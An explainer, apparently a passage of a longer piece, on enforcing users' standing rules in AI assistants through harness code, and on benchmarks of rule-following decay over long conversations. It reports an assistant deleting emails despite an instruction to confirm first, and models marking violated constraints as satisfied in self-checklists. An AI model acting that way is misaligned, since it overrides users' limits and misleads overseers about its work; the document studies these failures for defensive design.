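# Treating User Constraints as Runtime Invariants in Deployed AI Assistants

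## What does it mean to treat a user's instruction as an invariant?

AI assistants are programs built around a large language model, which takes in text and generates more text. Some only converse, while others also search the web, edit files, send email and book tables for their users. People often give these assistants standing rules, such as "keep replies under 100 words" or "never email anyone outside the company", and expect them to follow those rules until further notice. In most products, the model receives such a rule as one more sentence of input, and it usually complies, but not always.

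In programming, an invariant is a condition that must be true at every step of a program's run. Treating a user's instruction as an invariant means holding an assistant to that standard. If the user forbids emails to outside addresses, a single one is a failure, however many correct emails came before it. Nobody can guarantee this for a language model alone, so the practical question is how much of the enforcement the ordinary software around the model can take over, and for which rules.

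### From the user's message to the final reply

Engineers call that surrounding software the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and delivers the replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents are built around the same loop.

When the user sends a message, the harness assembles a prompt, which is the full text the model receives. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the user's standing instructions (which the harness gathers from several places), a note on the working directory, and finally the new message. Each item has a role that indicates its weight. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant. The standing instructions have the user role, so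 they rank below the system and developer items.

The model then generates either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or send an email. After a tool call, the harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can include hundreds of these rounds before the model replies to the user, which ends the turn. A session's trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

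The harness resends the conversation history with every new turn, so the prompt keeps growing. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call. As the conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older parts with a summary or dropping them. The trace need not shrink along with the prompt. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a design in which a log outside the context window keeps every event, so the harness can retrieve what compaction removed.

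A user's rule can be lost in this process before the model receives it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness loads a CLAUDE.md file from a subdirectory only once the agent works with another file there, and it skips any CLAUDE.md file larger than 4 MiB. Compaction can also remove a rule that the user gave only in conversation, because the summary may omit it. Claude Code pins the project's main instruction file, which means that the harness rereads the file from disk after compaction and puts it back into the prompt.

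In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her assistant, OpenClaw, had rapidly deleted messages from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the deletions reportedly began after the large inbox triggered compaction.

An assistant can also break a rule that appears in full in its prompt. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that it cannot guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflict.

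Code can inspect the process at several points. Claude Code lets users attach small programs called hooks to events in a session. A hook can run when the user submits a prompt, before compaction, before a tool call takes effect, or when the agent has finished responding. It receives a description of the event and, according to Anthropic's reference, can return a decision. It runs regardless of what the model has generated. The most useful points for enforcing users' rules are before a tool call executes, when code can stop an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email, and before a finished reply is delivered, when code can reject the text and the model can try again.

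### Which instructions persist

Not every instruction calls for this treatment. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, who built a test of how well models keep to a rule over a long dialogue, count an instruction as a persistent constraint if it meets four conditions:

- it stays active across turns;
- it is separable from the immediate task;
- at every turn, some possible response would satisfy it;
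- it binds only until the user updates or revokes it.

Their example is a restaurant search. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is an immediate request, which one good answer satisfies. "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a rule that also applies to later turns. If the user then asks for a place near the station, or one with a terrace, the assistant must still recommend a Spanish restaurant. If the user adds "If none are available, switch to French restaurants", the rule changes, and a French restaurant may now be the right answer.

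The third condition matters because instructions can conflict. Suppose a user limits replies to ten words and later asks for a 500-word essay. No response can satisfy both, so a failure at that turn doesn't show whether the rule persisted. Software can't resolve the conflict either and can only ask the user which instruction to follow.

Wang and colleagues use the term "side constraint" and define it in nearly the same way. Removing a side constraint changes which behavior is acceptable but not the goal of the task. The constraint lasts until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. As a practical test, they imagine that the user has changed the subject a few turns on and ask whether the instruction would remain in force. The restaurant rule passes because, although it has no bearing on a question about the weather, it still applies when the search resumes. The rule lapses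 when the search ends, but the user may never explicitly say that the search is over.

The idea is older than today's agents. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) covers persistent preferences that software adds to the prompt, such as a liking for Persian food that should shape the answer when the user later writes "I'm hungry". A central difficulty was picking out which of a user's instructions applied to the current conversation, and a harness that enforces rules has the same problem.

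A persistent constraint is an unusual invariant because the user can revise it, whereas a program's invariants normally stay the same for the whole run. *StateWise* (2026), which trains models to follow changing rules, defines two sets for each turn *t*. *A*ₜ holds the active constraints, and *R*ₜ holds those the user has revoked or replaced. A conversation succeeds only if the assistant satisfies every active constraint at every turn and never returns to following one that was withdrawn. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, likewise requires the assistant to follow each constraint until a new one replaces it. The invariant is therefore that the assistant satisfies whatever is in *A*ₜ at each turn, and a program that enforces it needs an accurate copy of *A*ₜ.

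The shopping assistant in *MACS* (2026) treats a shopper's brand exclusions as invariants. It adds each exclusion to the database query and to a filter on product titles, and keeps it in both until the shopper writes something like "actually HP is fine".

### Why usual compliance is not enough

Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, defines an invariant as a formula that is true in every state that a system can reach. To prove that a formula *I* is an invariant, one looks for a second formula, *Inv*, that meets three conditions:

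1. *Inv* is true in every initial state.
2. If *Inv* is true in some state, it is still true after any single step that the system can take from there.
3. Wherever *Inv* is true, *I* is true as well.

The first two conditions ensure that *Inv* holds in every state of a run, however long, and adding the third ensures that *I* does too.

The rule against outside email can be written as the formula "every message sent so far went only to company addresses", which can serve as both *I* and *Inv*. The formula is true at the start because nothing has been sent. In each step, the model generates output and the harness acts on it. If the harness sends every email the model requests, some possible step makes the formula false, so the proof fails at the second condition. It fails even if the model has never requested an email to an outside address, because the condition covers every step the system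 can take, not only those observed.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing can sample a model's behavior but cannot establish it, because code does not determine what the model will do, its behavior varies from run to run, and text in its input can steer it. A high success rate is also less reassuring than it seems. If a model complies on 99 turns out of 100 and the turns are independent, it gets through 50 turns without a violation only about 60 percent of the time.

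The proof succeeds once the harness refuses every email request that contains an outside address, because no step can then violate the formula, whatever the model generates. The model is as unpredictable as before, but it can no longer send email to an outside address.

### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues grade constraints by how firmly a program enforces them, and they apply this scale to 496 places where open-source agents call a model. The program states a prompt-only constraint to the model but never verifies it. For a code-checked constraint, the program tests the result and rejects or repairs any violation. The system cannot violate a capability-bound constraint because it lacks the means to do so.

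A mailbox experiment by Wang and colleagues can illustrate all three. Their agent had tools to list, read, send and delete email, and an instruction not to act until told to. Deletion calls went through without an approval step, so the instruction was prompt-only. If the harness had held each deletion until it found the user's approval on record, the rule would have been code-checked. If the agent had been given no deletion tool and had no other way to delete email, the rule would have been capability-bound.

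The levels are ordered by how hard a rule is to break. A prompt-only rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or hostile text in its input misleads it. According to Weng and colleagues, a code-checked rule fails only through a bug in the check. That holds for the condition the code tests, which may differ from the rule the user had in mind. The top level also has a drawback, because an agent with no deletion tool cannot delete anything even after the user confirms, unless the harness provides the tool at that point.

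Three techniques can raise a rule above the prompt-only level. A contract states what a component may assume and what it must guarantee in return. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* gives the example of an airline that is obliged to carry only customers who have paid and arrived on time. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the trace and can block an action before it takes effect. A final-stage checker tests the finished reply before the user receives it.

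### Four rules to try them on

Four rules will serve as test cases throughout:

1. Replies of at most 100 words.
2. No email outside the company.
3. Delete nothing until I confirm.
4. Never sound condescending.

All four forbid something, so computer scientists would call them safety properties, as opposed to liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen. They have little else in common. To check any of them, a program needs a predicate (a test that returns true or false) and access to whatever the predicate is about.

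To check the word limit, the predicate needs the finished reply and a definition of a word. Someone has to decide whether a hyphenated compound counts once or twice, how to count web addresses and program code, and whether a letter that the user asked the assistant to draft is part of the "reply". Zhu and Yuan note that ordinary deterministic checks can often determine whether a reply follows numerical and format rules. But many applications display text as the model generates it, so the user has read word 101 before any program can reject the reply. To prevent this, the harness would have to hold the text back until it is complete.

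The email rule concerns tool calls, so the check has to run before the harness executes them. It must read every field that can hold an address, including CC and BCC, which the email tool in the experiment by Wang and colleagues accepts. It also needs a list or some other criterion for deciding who belongs to the company, since contractors may have company addresses and an internal mailing list may have outside members. If the assistant can also send mail another way, such as by running a command on the user's computer, the check has to cover that too.

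Deletion is harder to judge because the same call to delete the same message is a violation before the user confirms and permissible afterwards. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a tutorial on a language for specifying systems, gives a similar example, in which no snapshot can show whether a particular server has been online the whole time. A checker for this rule therefore needs the trace, or at least a stored record of whether the user has confirmed, which the harness updates as messages arrive. Someone must also define confirmation. In the mailbox experiment, the scripted user wrote things like "Keep going", which Wang and colleagues did not count as permission to delete. A real user's "fine, go on" is less clear, and so is whether one yes covers a single message, the batch under discussion or everything afterwards. "Delete" needs a definition too, because the experiment's deletion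 tool only moved messages to the trash, and the researchers counted each move as a deletion.

Condescension can't be detected by reading a field in a tool call or comparing a count with a limit. A check would need the reply and the conversation before it, since an explanation that suits a beginner can sound condescending to an expert. It would also need a standard, such as the user's own reaction, a typical reader's view or a written description of the offending tone, and a person or system to apply that standard. For rules that depend on meaning, Zhu and Yuan use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the dialogue and determines whether the reply satisfies the constraint. If the harness includes such a judge, the result of the check depends on a second model's output.

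## How much does instruction-following decline in long conversations?

How much a harness has to enforce depends on how often models break a rule stated only in the prompt. Researchers usually measure this by scripting a conversation in which the user gives a rule early and then moves on to other things, and checking the later replies against the rule. In most of these tests, compliance falls as the conversation grows. The drop ranges from less than one percentage point to more than half, and much of that variation depends on what else grows with the conversation.

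### Fifty turns with one rule or several

The most detailed results come from *SEQUOR* (May 2026), which contains 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. *SEQUOR* takes its rules from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. It keeps a rule only if the rule suits most tasks, models seldom satisfy it without being told to, and three LLM judges usually agree on whether a reply follows it. The remaining 1,446 rules, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", concern the form and style of replies, so they resemble the 100-word limit but not the rules about email and deletion.

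The user in each conversation is one of 200 invented people, each with a series of 50 everyday questions. The test conditions use the same questions and differ only in their rules. A reply counts as correct if an LLM judge finds that it satisfies every rule in force at that turn, so the judge's mistakes affect the scores. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last in four of the five conditions.

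| How the rules arrive | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the first turn | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three rules in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at first, then another every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Up to three rules at random points, adding to earlier ones or replacing them | 27% | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models tested, declined far less than average. But in the two conditions that end with three rules in force, it followed all three in fewer than 60 percent of conversations at turn 50. The other ten models are open-weight. The test didn't include the strongest commercial models, so its averages mostly describe systems well below the best available.

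The 63 percent figure combines the effects of a longer conversation and more rules. The model has one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50, so accuracy would drop even if the conversation's length did no harm. A fairer comparison starts when the third rule arrives, at turn 11 or turn 21. From then on, the number of rules and the length of the conversation match the condition that gives all three rules at once, but accuracy is still lower when the rules came one at a time. *SEQUOR* suggests that models may lose track of the earlier rules or fail to combine them with the new ones, but does not test which explanation is right.

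In the fifth condition, a new rule replaced the old one every 5 or 10 turns, and accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time. Even at turn 41, models followed a new rule about as well as they had followed the first, so length alone had not ruined their ability to follow instructions. Their compliance declined in the turns after each rule was given, often faster after a replacement than after the first turn.

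Some of the 26 percent decline in the one-rule result may have occurred because the model no longer received the rule. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the test harness removed the oldest part, which contained the rule. The random condition avoids this problem because the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy there still fell by 27 percent on average.

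### Stronger models and other designs

Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, tested stronger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their benchmark, EvolIF, consists of 150 dialogues in which a simulated user adds, changes and withdraws rules, switches topics and sometimes returns to an earlier one. A session has no fixed length and ends when the model fails three turns in a row, which represents a user running out of patience.

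GPT-5's sessions lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it satisfied every current rule in 14.1 of them. Its longest unbroken run of correct replies averaged 8.8 turns. Mistral Large 3's sessions lasted 7.9 turns, with a longest run of 2.8. For all ten models, sessions ended at the highest rate around turns 4 to 5 and again around turns 11 to 12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a shared limit on how much complexity the models can track. The stopping rule partly explains the first peak, since no session can end before the third turn. The 8.8-turn figure matters most to a user who wants a rule to hold throughout, because it means even the best model in this test typically broke a rule within a conversation of ordinary length.

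In a much simpler experiment, *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested a single rule, that answers must have at most five sentences. In one condition, a single message stated the limit and asked a question that invited a long answer. In the other, the user stated the limit at the start of a 5- to 15-turn dialogue and asked the question at the end, after unrelated talk. GPT-4o kept to the limit in 96 percent of the single-message cases and 63 percent of the longer dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96 to 89 percent and GPT-4o-mini from 93 to 24. Across all nine models, the rate fell from 76 to 40 percent.

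Within the longer dialogues, however, accuracy did not fall steadily with the number of turns. It was 40 percent at five turns, 28 at six, 38 at seven and 25 at eleven. (The paper also mentions a peak of 96 percent at ten turns, but that number matches its results for choosing tools, not for the sentence limit.) Myung concludes that length alone is not the main cause and points to distractions and competing requests. A few turns of other talk between the rule and the question were enough to cause the large loss.

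Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, controlled more of the conversation by writing the whole history themselves. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 rules that a reply clearly either follows or breaks, such as "Respond using bullet points" or a ban on the letter "y". The user states one rule in the first turn. Prewritten trivia questions and answers, or small talk, fill the middle, and the model under test writes only the final reply, after 10, 25 or 50 turns.

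With the trivia unchanged, Llama 3 70B complied in 62.5 percent of cases after 10 turns, 52.9 percent after 25 and 49.3 percent after 50. Gemma 2 27B fell from 70.0 to 66.1 to 56.1 percent at the same points. Both models are old by now. Fifty turns of trivia total fewer than 5,000 tokens, so the decline does not require a very long prompt.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested role-play in much longer conversations. They instructed seven models to play fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, for more than 100 exchanges. The longest dialogues ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and always fit within its context window. Over time, the models matched the character's style less closely, showed less knowledge of the character and stayed in role less well. The replies drifted toward what the same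 model produces when it has no character to play, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41 percent.

The character faded faster when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. That difference remained after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. Interview questions repeatedly prompt the model to answer in character, whereas it can answer a request for a shortbread recipe in its default manner. A user who wants a tone that differs from the model's usual one probably faces the same drift, especially when using the assistant for ordinary tasks.

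The role-play study also added new formatting instructions at the end of dialogues of various lengths. Accuracy on these instructions declined steadily as task dialogues got longer and fluctuated without a trend across interview lengths, though most of the changes were not statistically significant. Like the recovery that *SEQUOR* found when a rule was replaced, these results indicate that models follow a recent instruction fairly well even late in a conversation.

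### Tests that found little or no decline

Other results differ from the general trend. In the benchmark by Zhu and Yuan, average success fell only from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12, with the clearest decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

At first sight, the most striking counterexample is a 200-turn test in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025). The researchers gave each model 12 facts or rules at the start, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a secret key. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text, and the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time. By then it had received at least 56,000 words of distracting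 text. A DeepSeek model made no mistakes on the 12 items in the full 200 turns.

This is good evidence that a model can find old information in a long, messy conversation, but weaker evidence that it will obey rules. Ma and Liu mostly scored recall, and the models kept restating the items in their summaries, so a recent copy was usually available. Recalling an instruction doesn't guarantee following it. In a separate experiment in the same paper, without a long conversation, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when the prompt asked for 1,000. The test also rewarded resisting changes. When the user proposed changing the project's name, GPT-4o cited the original name and asked for clarification. That was the right response to a planted contradiction, but a real user might have wanted the change.

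*ComplexIF*, a November 2026 benchmark by Xu, Chen and colleagues, poses a more serious challenge. Its 1,245 program-checked tasks each have one to three rules and four to ten user turns, and researchers can set the two numbers independently. A model passes a task only if its final reply satisfies every rule. Across 14 models, conversation length had no detectable effect in that range. Models also did not break early rules more often than recent ones.

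By contrast, increasing the number of rules from one to three cut most models' pass rates to about a third of what they had been. The best model on these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4 percent of them, and the average was 25.1 percent. The rules were deliberately awkward, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well models follow simple rules like a word limit. But they show that a model can fail often in a long conversation for reasons unrelated to the conversation's length.

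This seems to conflict with *SEQUOR*, where accuracy fell within the five or ten turns between replacements. The two tests differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In *SEQUOR*, each model continues from its own replies, including any that broke the rule. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies in advance, and the model under test adds only the last one. A history with fewer violations may protect against decline. This explanation remains a guess because the two benchmarks also use different models and rules, but VerIFY supports it with an experiment on that variable, which is discussed with the arithmetic below.

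### More turns, more tokens, more rules

A long conversation usually has more turns, more tokens and more rules than a short one. Each of these can make instruction-following worse in a different way, though people often call all three "length". Each turn adds a request that may conflict with the rule and a reply that the model may imitate. More tokens mean more text in which the model has to find the rule. An additional rule gives every reply another way to fail, even in the first turn.

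If instruction-following declines because the conversation has too many tokens, trimming long tool results should help. If it declines because there are too many rules, trimming won't help, but moving some of the rules into code will.

Several tests can isolate the effect of the number of rules on instruction-following. ComplexIF does so directly, over a short range of turns, and *SEQUOR* compares one rule with three at the same turn of otherwise identical conversations. Both find that instruction-following gets much worse with more rules. EvolIF and the *SEQUOR* condition that adds rules over time cannot separate this effect from that of conversation length, because their rules change as turns and tokens accumulate.

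The effects of turns and tokens are harder to separate because almost every added turn adds text. VerIFY comes closest to separating them because it uses two kinds of filler. Twenty-five turns of trivia average 2,331 tokens and fifty turns of small talk average 2,787, so the small talk has twice the turns but only a fifth more text. Compliance was slightly better after the small talk in all four models (60.7 percent against 52.9 for Llama 3 70B), though it should have been clearly worse if the number of turns were what mattered. When both fillers ran for 50 turns, three of the four models did clearly worse with the wordier trivia and the fourth did slightly worse.

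That suggests the decline depends on tokens rather than turns, but small talk also differs from trivia in content, and its short replies may satisfy more of the rules. In the role-play study, the kind of dialogue mattered even after controlling for token counts. The 200-turn test also shows that recall can remain intact after a great many tokens.

To separate the effects of turns, tokens and rules, an experiment would need to divide the same text into few turns or many, with one rule and with several. None of these tests does that. So although it is well established that adding rules makes models follow instructions less reliably, the separate effects of turns and tokens remain uncertain.

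### From a rate per turn to an invariant

The figures so far are mostly averages over replies, but an invariant fails at the first violation. If a model complies with probability *p* at each turn, and the turns are independent, its probability of completing *n* turns without a violation is *p*ⁿ. For 50 turns, 99 percent compliance per turn gives the 60 percent already mentioned. At 90 percent compliance, the probability falls to about half of one percent.

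If the compliance rate declines during a conversation, the probability of completing the session without a violation is the product of the rates at each turn, rather than a single rate raised to the number of turns. A model that starts at 99 percent and declines evenly to 90 percent by turn 50 would complete only about 6 percent of sessions without a violation. To keep 95 percent of 50-turn sessions free of violations, it would need to comply about 99.9 percent of the time at every turn.

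Tests of ordinary size cannot confirm a rate that high. One model in the benchmark by Zhu and Yuan passed all 125 of its probes. If the probes are independent, that result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 2.4 percent. At that rate, only about 30 percent of 50-turn sessions would have no failures. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

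Failures tend to come in runs, so the assumption of independence is wrong. The best evidence is an experiment in which Robinette and colleagues rewrote the earlier replies in the conversation so that all of them followed the rule in one version and all of them broke it in another. Both versions had the same number of turns and nearly the same number of tokens. After 50 turns of trivia, Llama 3 70B complied in 77.5 percent of cases if the earlier replies had complied and in 16.1 percent if they had not. The model was continuing the pattern in the earlier replies. Differences in difficulty between conversations can't explain the gap, because the researchers controlled the history.

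EvolIF shows runs of failures in models' own conversations. GPT-5 satisfied all current rules in 73 percent of its turns overall, but in only 29 percent of turns that followed a failure, and no other model did better. If its failures had been independent, it would have lasted about 68 turns on average before failing three times in a row, but it lasted 19. Models may be imitating their earlier mistakes, but a rule that is hard for the model and stays in force from turn to turn would produce a run of failures even without imitation.

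At a given average failure rate, the number of sessions without a failure depends on how the failures cluster, as the table shows for 50 turns. The third column is based on a model that complies 29 percent of the time on the turn after a failure, as GPT-5 did, with the rate of new failures adjusted to keep the average the same. The last column gives the limits for any pattern of failures.

| Average compliance per turn | Clean sessions if failures are independent | Clean sessions if failures come in runs | Lowest and highest possible share |
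|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 95% to 99.9% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 85.7% | 50% to 99% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 0% to 90% |

The share of sessions with no violations is highest when all the violations fall in a few sessions, with one at every turn, and lowest when they are spread across as many sessions as possible. The average number of violations is the same throughout a row of the table. At 90 percent compliance, it is five per 50-turn session, whether every session has a few or a minority have many.

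Whether clustered or scattered failures are worse depends on the rule. One violation of the ban on outside email may do all the damage, so a user is better off if failures cluster in fewer sessions. With a word limit, one long reply is a small annoyance, but a run of them means the assistant has in effect dropped the rule until someone intervenes.

Failures on different rules within one reply show the same dependence. Suppose a model in ComplexIF satisfies a single rule 41 percent of the time. If its success rate with three such rules is a third of that, it satisfies all three nearly 14 percent of the time, whereas independent failures would give about 7 percent. Some of the gap may come from how Xu and colleagues built the benchmark. They discarded every task that a strong model failed to solve in eight attempts, which probably removed the hardest combinations.

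Even when failures cluster in the same conversations, the share of conversations without a violation can't exceed the compliance rate at the worst turn. In *SEQUOR*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's compliance rate was below 60 percent at turn 50 in both conditions that end with three rules, so more than 40 percent of those conversations contained a violation.

A harness that rejects the first bad reply and keeps it out of the history prevents one violation. The experiment with rewritten replies suggests that it may also make the next one less likely.

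### Which models and which rules

Models across families commonly follow a rule less reliably as the conversation moves further from it. The decline is large when several rules apply or when the rule runs against the model's habits. It varies by model, and larger models generally decline less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues confirmed this statistically for role-play, although even the largest models they tested declined. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the five-sentence limit is consistent with this pattern.

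Reasoning before the reply also helps. In ComplexIF, it raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. A newer version of a model may not do much better, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored barely higher than Sonnet 4.5 in ComplexIF.

A good result on one test also does not guarantee a good result on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the program-checked tasks in ComplexIF but came last of seven models in the benchmark by Zhu and Yuan. The newest models in these tests include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the leading laboratories have since released stronger ones. The best assistants in use today may therefore fail much less often than the measured rates suggest. A developer who needs a current failure rate has to measure it for the specific model and rule.

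The type of rule matters at least as much as the model. In EvolIF, models did best on rules to include or leave out specific content, and worst on some that required planning at the level of words and characters. In VerIFY, compliance fell more for style rules than for a group made up mostly of prohibitions, such as never using a certain word. With trivia as filler, Llama 3 70B's compliance with style rules fell from 44.6 percent at 10 turns to 27.7 percent at 50, while its compliance with the other group fell from 78.0 to 68.0 percent.

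Compliance rates overstate how well models follow the prohibitions. Robinette and colleagues also ran conversations in which nobody stated the rule. In these, Llama 3 70B still "complied" 63.3 percent of the time at 50 turns, because many replies gave it no occasion to use the forbidden word. Stating the rule raised compliance by 13 points at 10 turns but by less than 5 at 50 turns. Similarly, an assistant may go fifty turns without emailing an outside address only because no task called for it, so a meaningful test of the email rule has to include requests likely to make the model break it.

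## Why do models break rules they can still recite?

An assistant sometimes breaks a standing rule because compaction removed the rule from its prompt. But models also break rules that are still in the prompt and that they can repeat accurately when asked. A harness can fix the first problem by putting the missing rule back, but the second may need a different remedy.

To find out which failure has occurred, a researcher has to ask the model to state the rule at about the moment the model breaks it. But asking reminds the model of the rule and may change what it does next.

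### Asking for the rule without giving a reminder

Zhu and Yuan get around this by forking the conversation. In their benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, the user states one rule and then asks related questions that never repeat it. At a chosen turn, the researchers copy the conversation. They ask the model to list its active instructions in one copy and give it the next ordinary request in the other, so the two responses can't affect each other. If the model states the rule in one copy and breaks it in the other, it has not forgotten the rule. In one example, the rule was "Never recommend any product priced above $50," and eight turns later GPT-5.4 recommended headphones costing $349.

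Seven models each produced 125 scored replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 90.4 percent, and the other five passed between 94.4 and 100 percent. In 70 of the 79 failures, or 88.6 percent, the model could still state the rule. Gemini accounts for 47 of the failures. Without it, the share is 27 of 32, or 84.4 percent, and the small sample gives a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 93 percent. The results by rule type are even less reliable. Each model faced only 25 tests per type, so one reply moves a score by four points, and the paper gives two different sets of averages.

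Some of the 79 failures may also be poor answers that broke no rule, because a reply passed only if it both obeyed the rule and answered the user's question properly. In a smaller follow-up, Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately for 70 replies. Thirty failed the combined test, but 17 of those had kept the rule. The model could state the rule in only three of the 13 replies that broke it. The other ten came from Gemini, which never restated the rule in this follow-up, and Claude, which did so once in ten attempts. Gemini's result is hard to reconcile with the main test, where it stated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures. In at least one case Claude refused to reveal its instructions while obeying them, so a failed recitation doesn't always mean the model has lost the rule.

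A third test avoids most of these problems. It leaves out Gemini, checks the replies with code, and runs to 50 turns. At turn 50, the six remaining models obeyed the rule in 65 of 72 cases, and they could still state it in all seven cases where they broke it. Five of the seven violations involved counting something within the reply, such as ending each answer with its exact word count. A model can remember such a rule and still miscount, which is a reason to have a program count the words for the 100-word limit.

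### Breaking the brief while improving the proposal

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides a larger set of cases through a benchmark called DriftBench. A model receives a research brief with five to eight hard constraints, such as resource limits or a minimum sample size, and three to five forbidden moves. It writes a proposal and revises it over six turns. In the pressure condition, the user keeps asking for more, with requests like "Make it more novel". In a neutral condition, the user only writes "Continue." After each of the first five turns, the benchmark prompts the model in a forked copy of the conversation to restate the brief. Kruthof analyzes 2,116 of the 2,146 published runs, excluding 30 left over from a pilot.

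The models restated the brief almost perfectly. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers hit a length limit, but when Kruthof reran them with a higher limit, it too restated the brief correctly. The conversations filled at most 6.3 percent of the context window, so nothing had been cut from the prompt. Yet many final proposals departed from the brief. The table gives the "knows-but-violates" rate, the share of pressured runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but did not fully follow them in its final proposal.

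| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges disagree so much because the measure is strict. A run counts as a violation even if the proposal only stretches one of five to eight constraints, and 91 percent of the Opus judge's positive cases were stretches. On average, that judge found 3 to 15 percent of the constraints unsatisfied, depending on the model. Human raters, who give a firmer figure, found at least one outright violation in 36.6 percent of the pressured runs they rated, compared with 7.7 percent of single-turn proposals.

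The models also misreported their compliance. The instructions asked them to end with a checklist of the constraints. The judge found 282 departures from a constraint across the five commercial models. The checklist mentioned the constraint in 229 of those cases, marked it as satisfied in 223, and never flagged a problem. Having a harness ask the model whether it followed a rule therefore provides very little information.

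Models can still recite an instruction even when their compliance declines much more steeply. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told conversational voice models to keep a certain tone, accent, volume or speed. GPT-4o mini's success at sounding sad fell by an average of 65 points after the first turn, though it named the instruction correctly every time the researchers asked.

### Bans and requirements in the same reply

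It is odd for a model that still has all its rules to break some and keep others in the same reply. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, proposes that the form of a rule determines whether the model follows it. An omission rule forbids the model from doing something, and a commission rule requires it to produce something.

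The experiment has 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, a scripted session, the model helps engineers investigate a server fault. In turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules that a program can check. Three commission rules require it to begin each reply with "STATUS:", include the incident number, and end with an audit tag. Five omission rules forbid bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". Generic prompts follow until the user asks for a detailed incident report between turn 5 and turn 25, and only this report is scored.

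The trials come in three versions. The first adds nothing to the prompt. The second adds 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third adds 20 definitions of similar length that are unrelated to cloud operations or security.

In the headline result, Mistral Large 3 without added tools went from 73 percent compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while still including the incident number in every report. Only four of the 12 models have results for individual rules. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, showed no decay and broke the bullet-point ban twice in 363 trials. The table shows compliance for the other three at turns 5 and 25, without added tools.

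| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |
| Include incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
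| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| End with audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |

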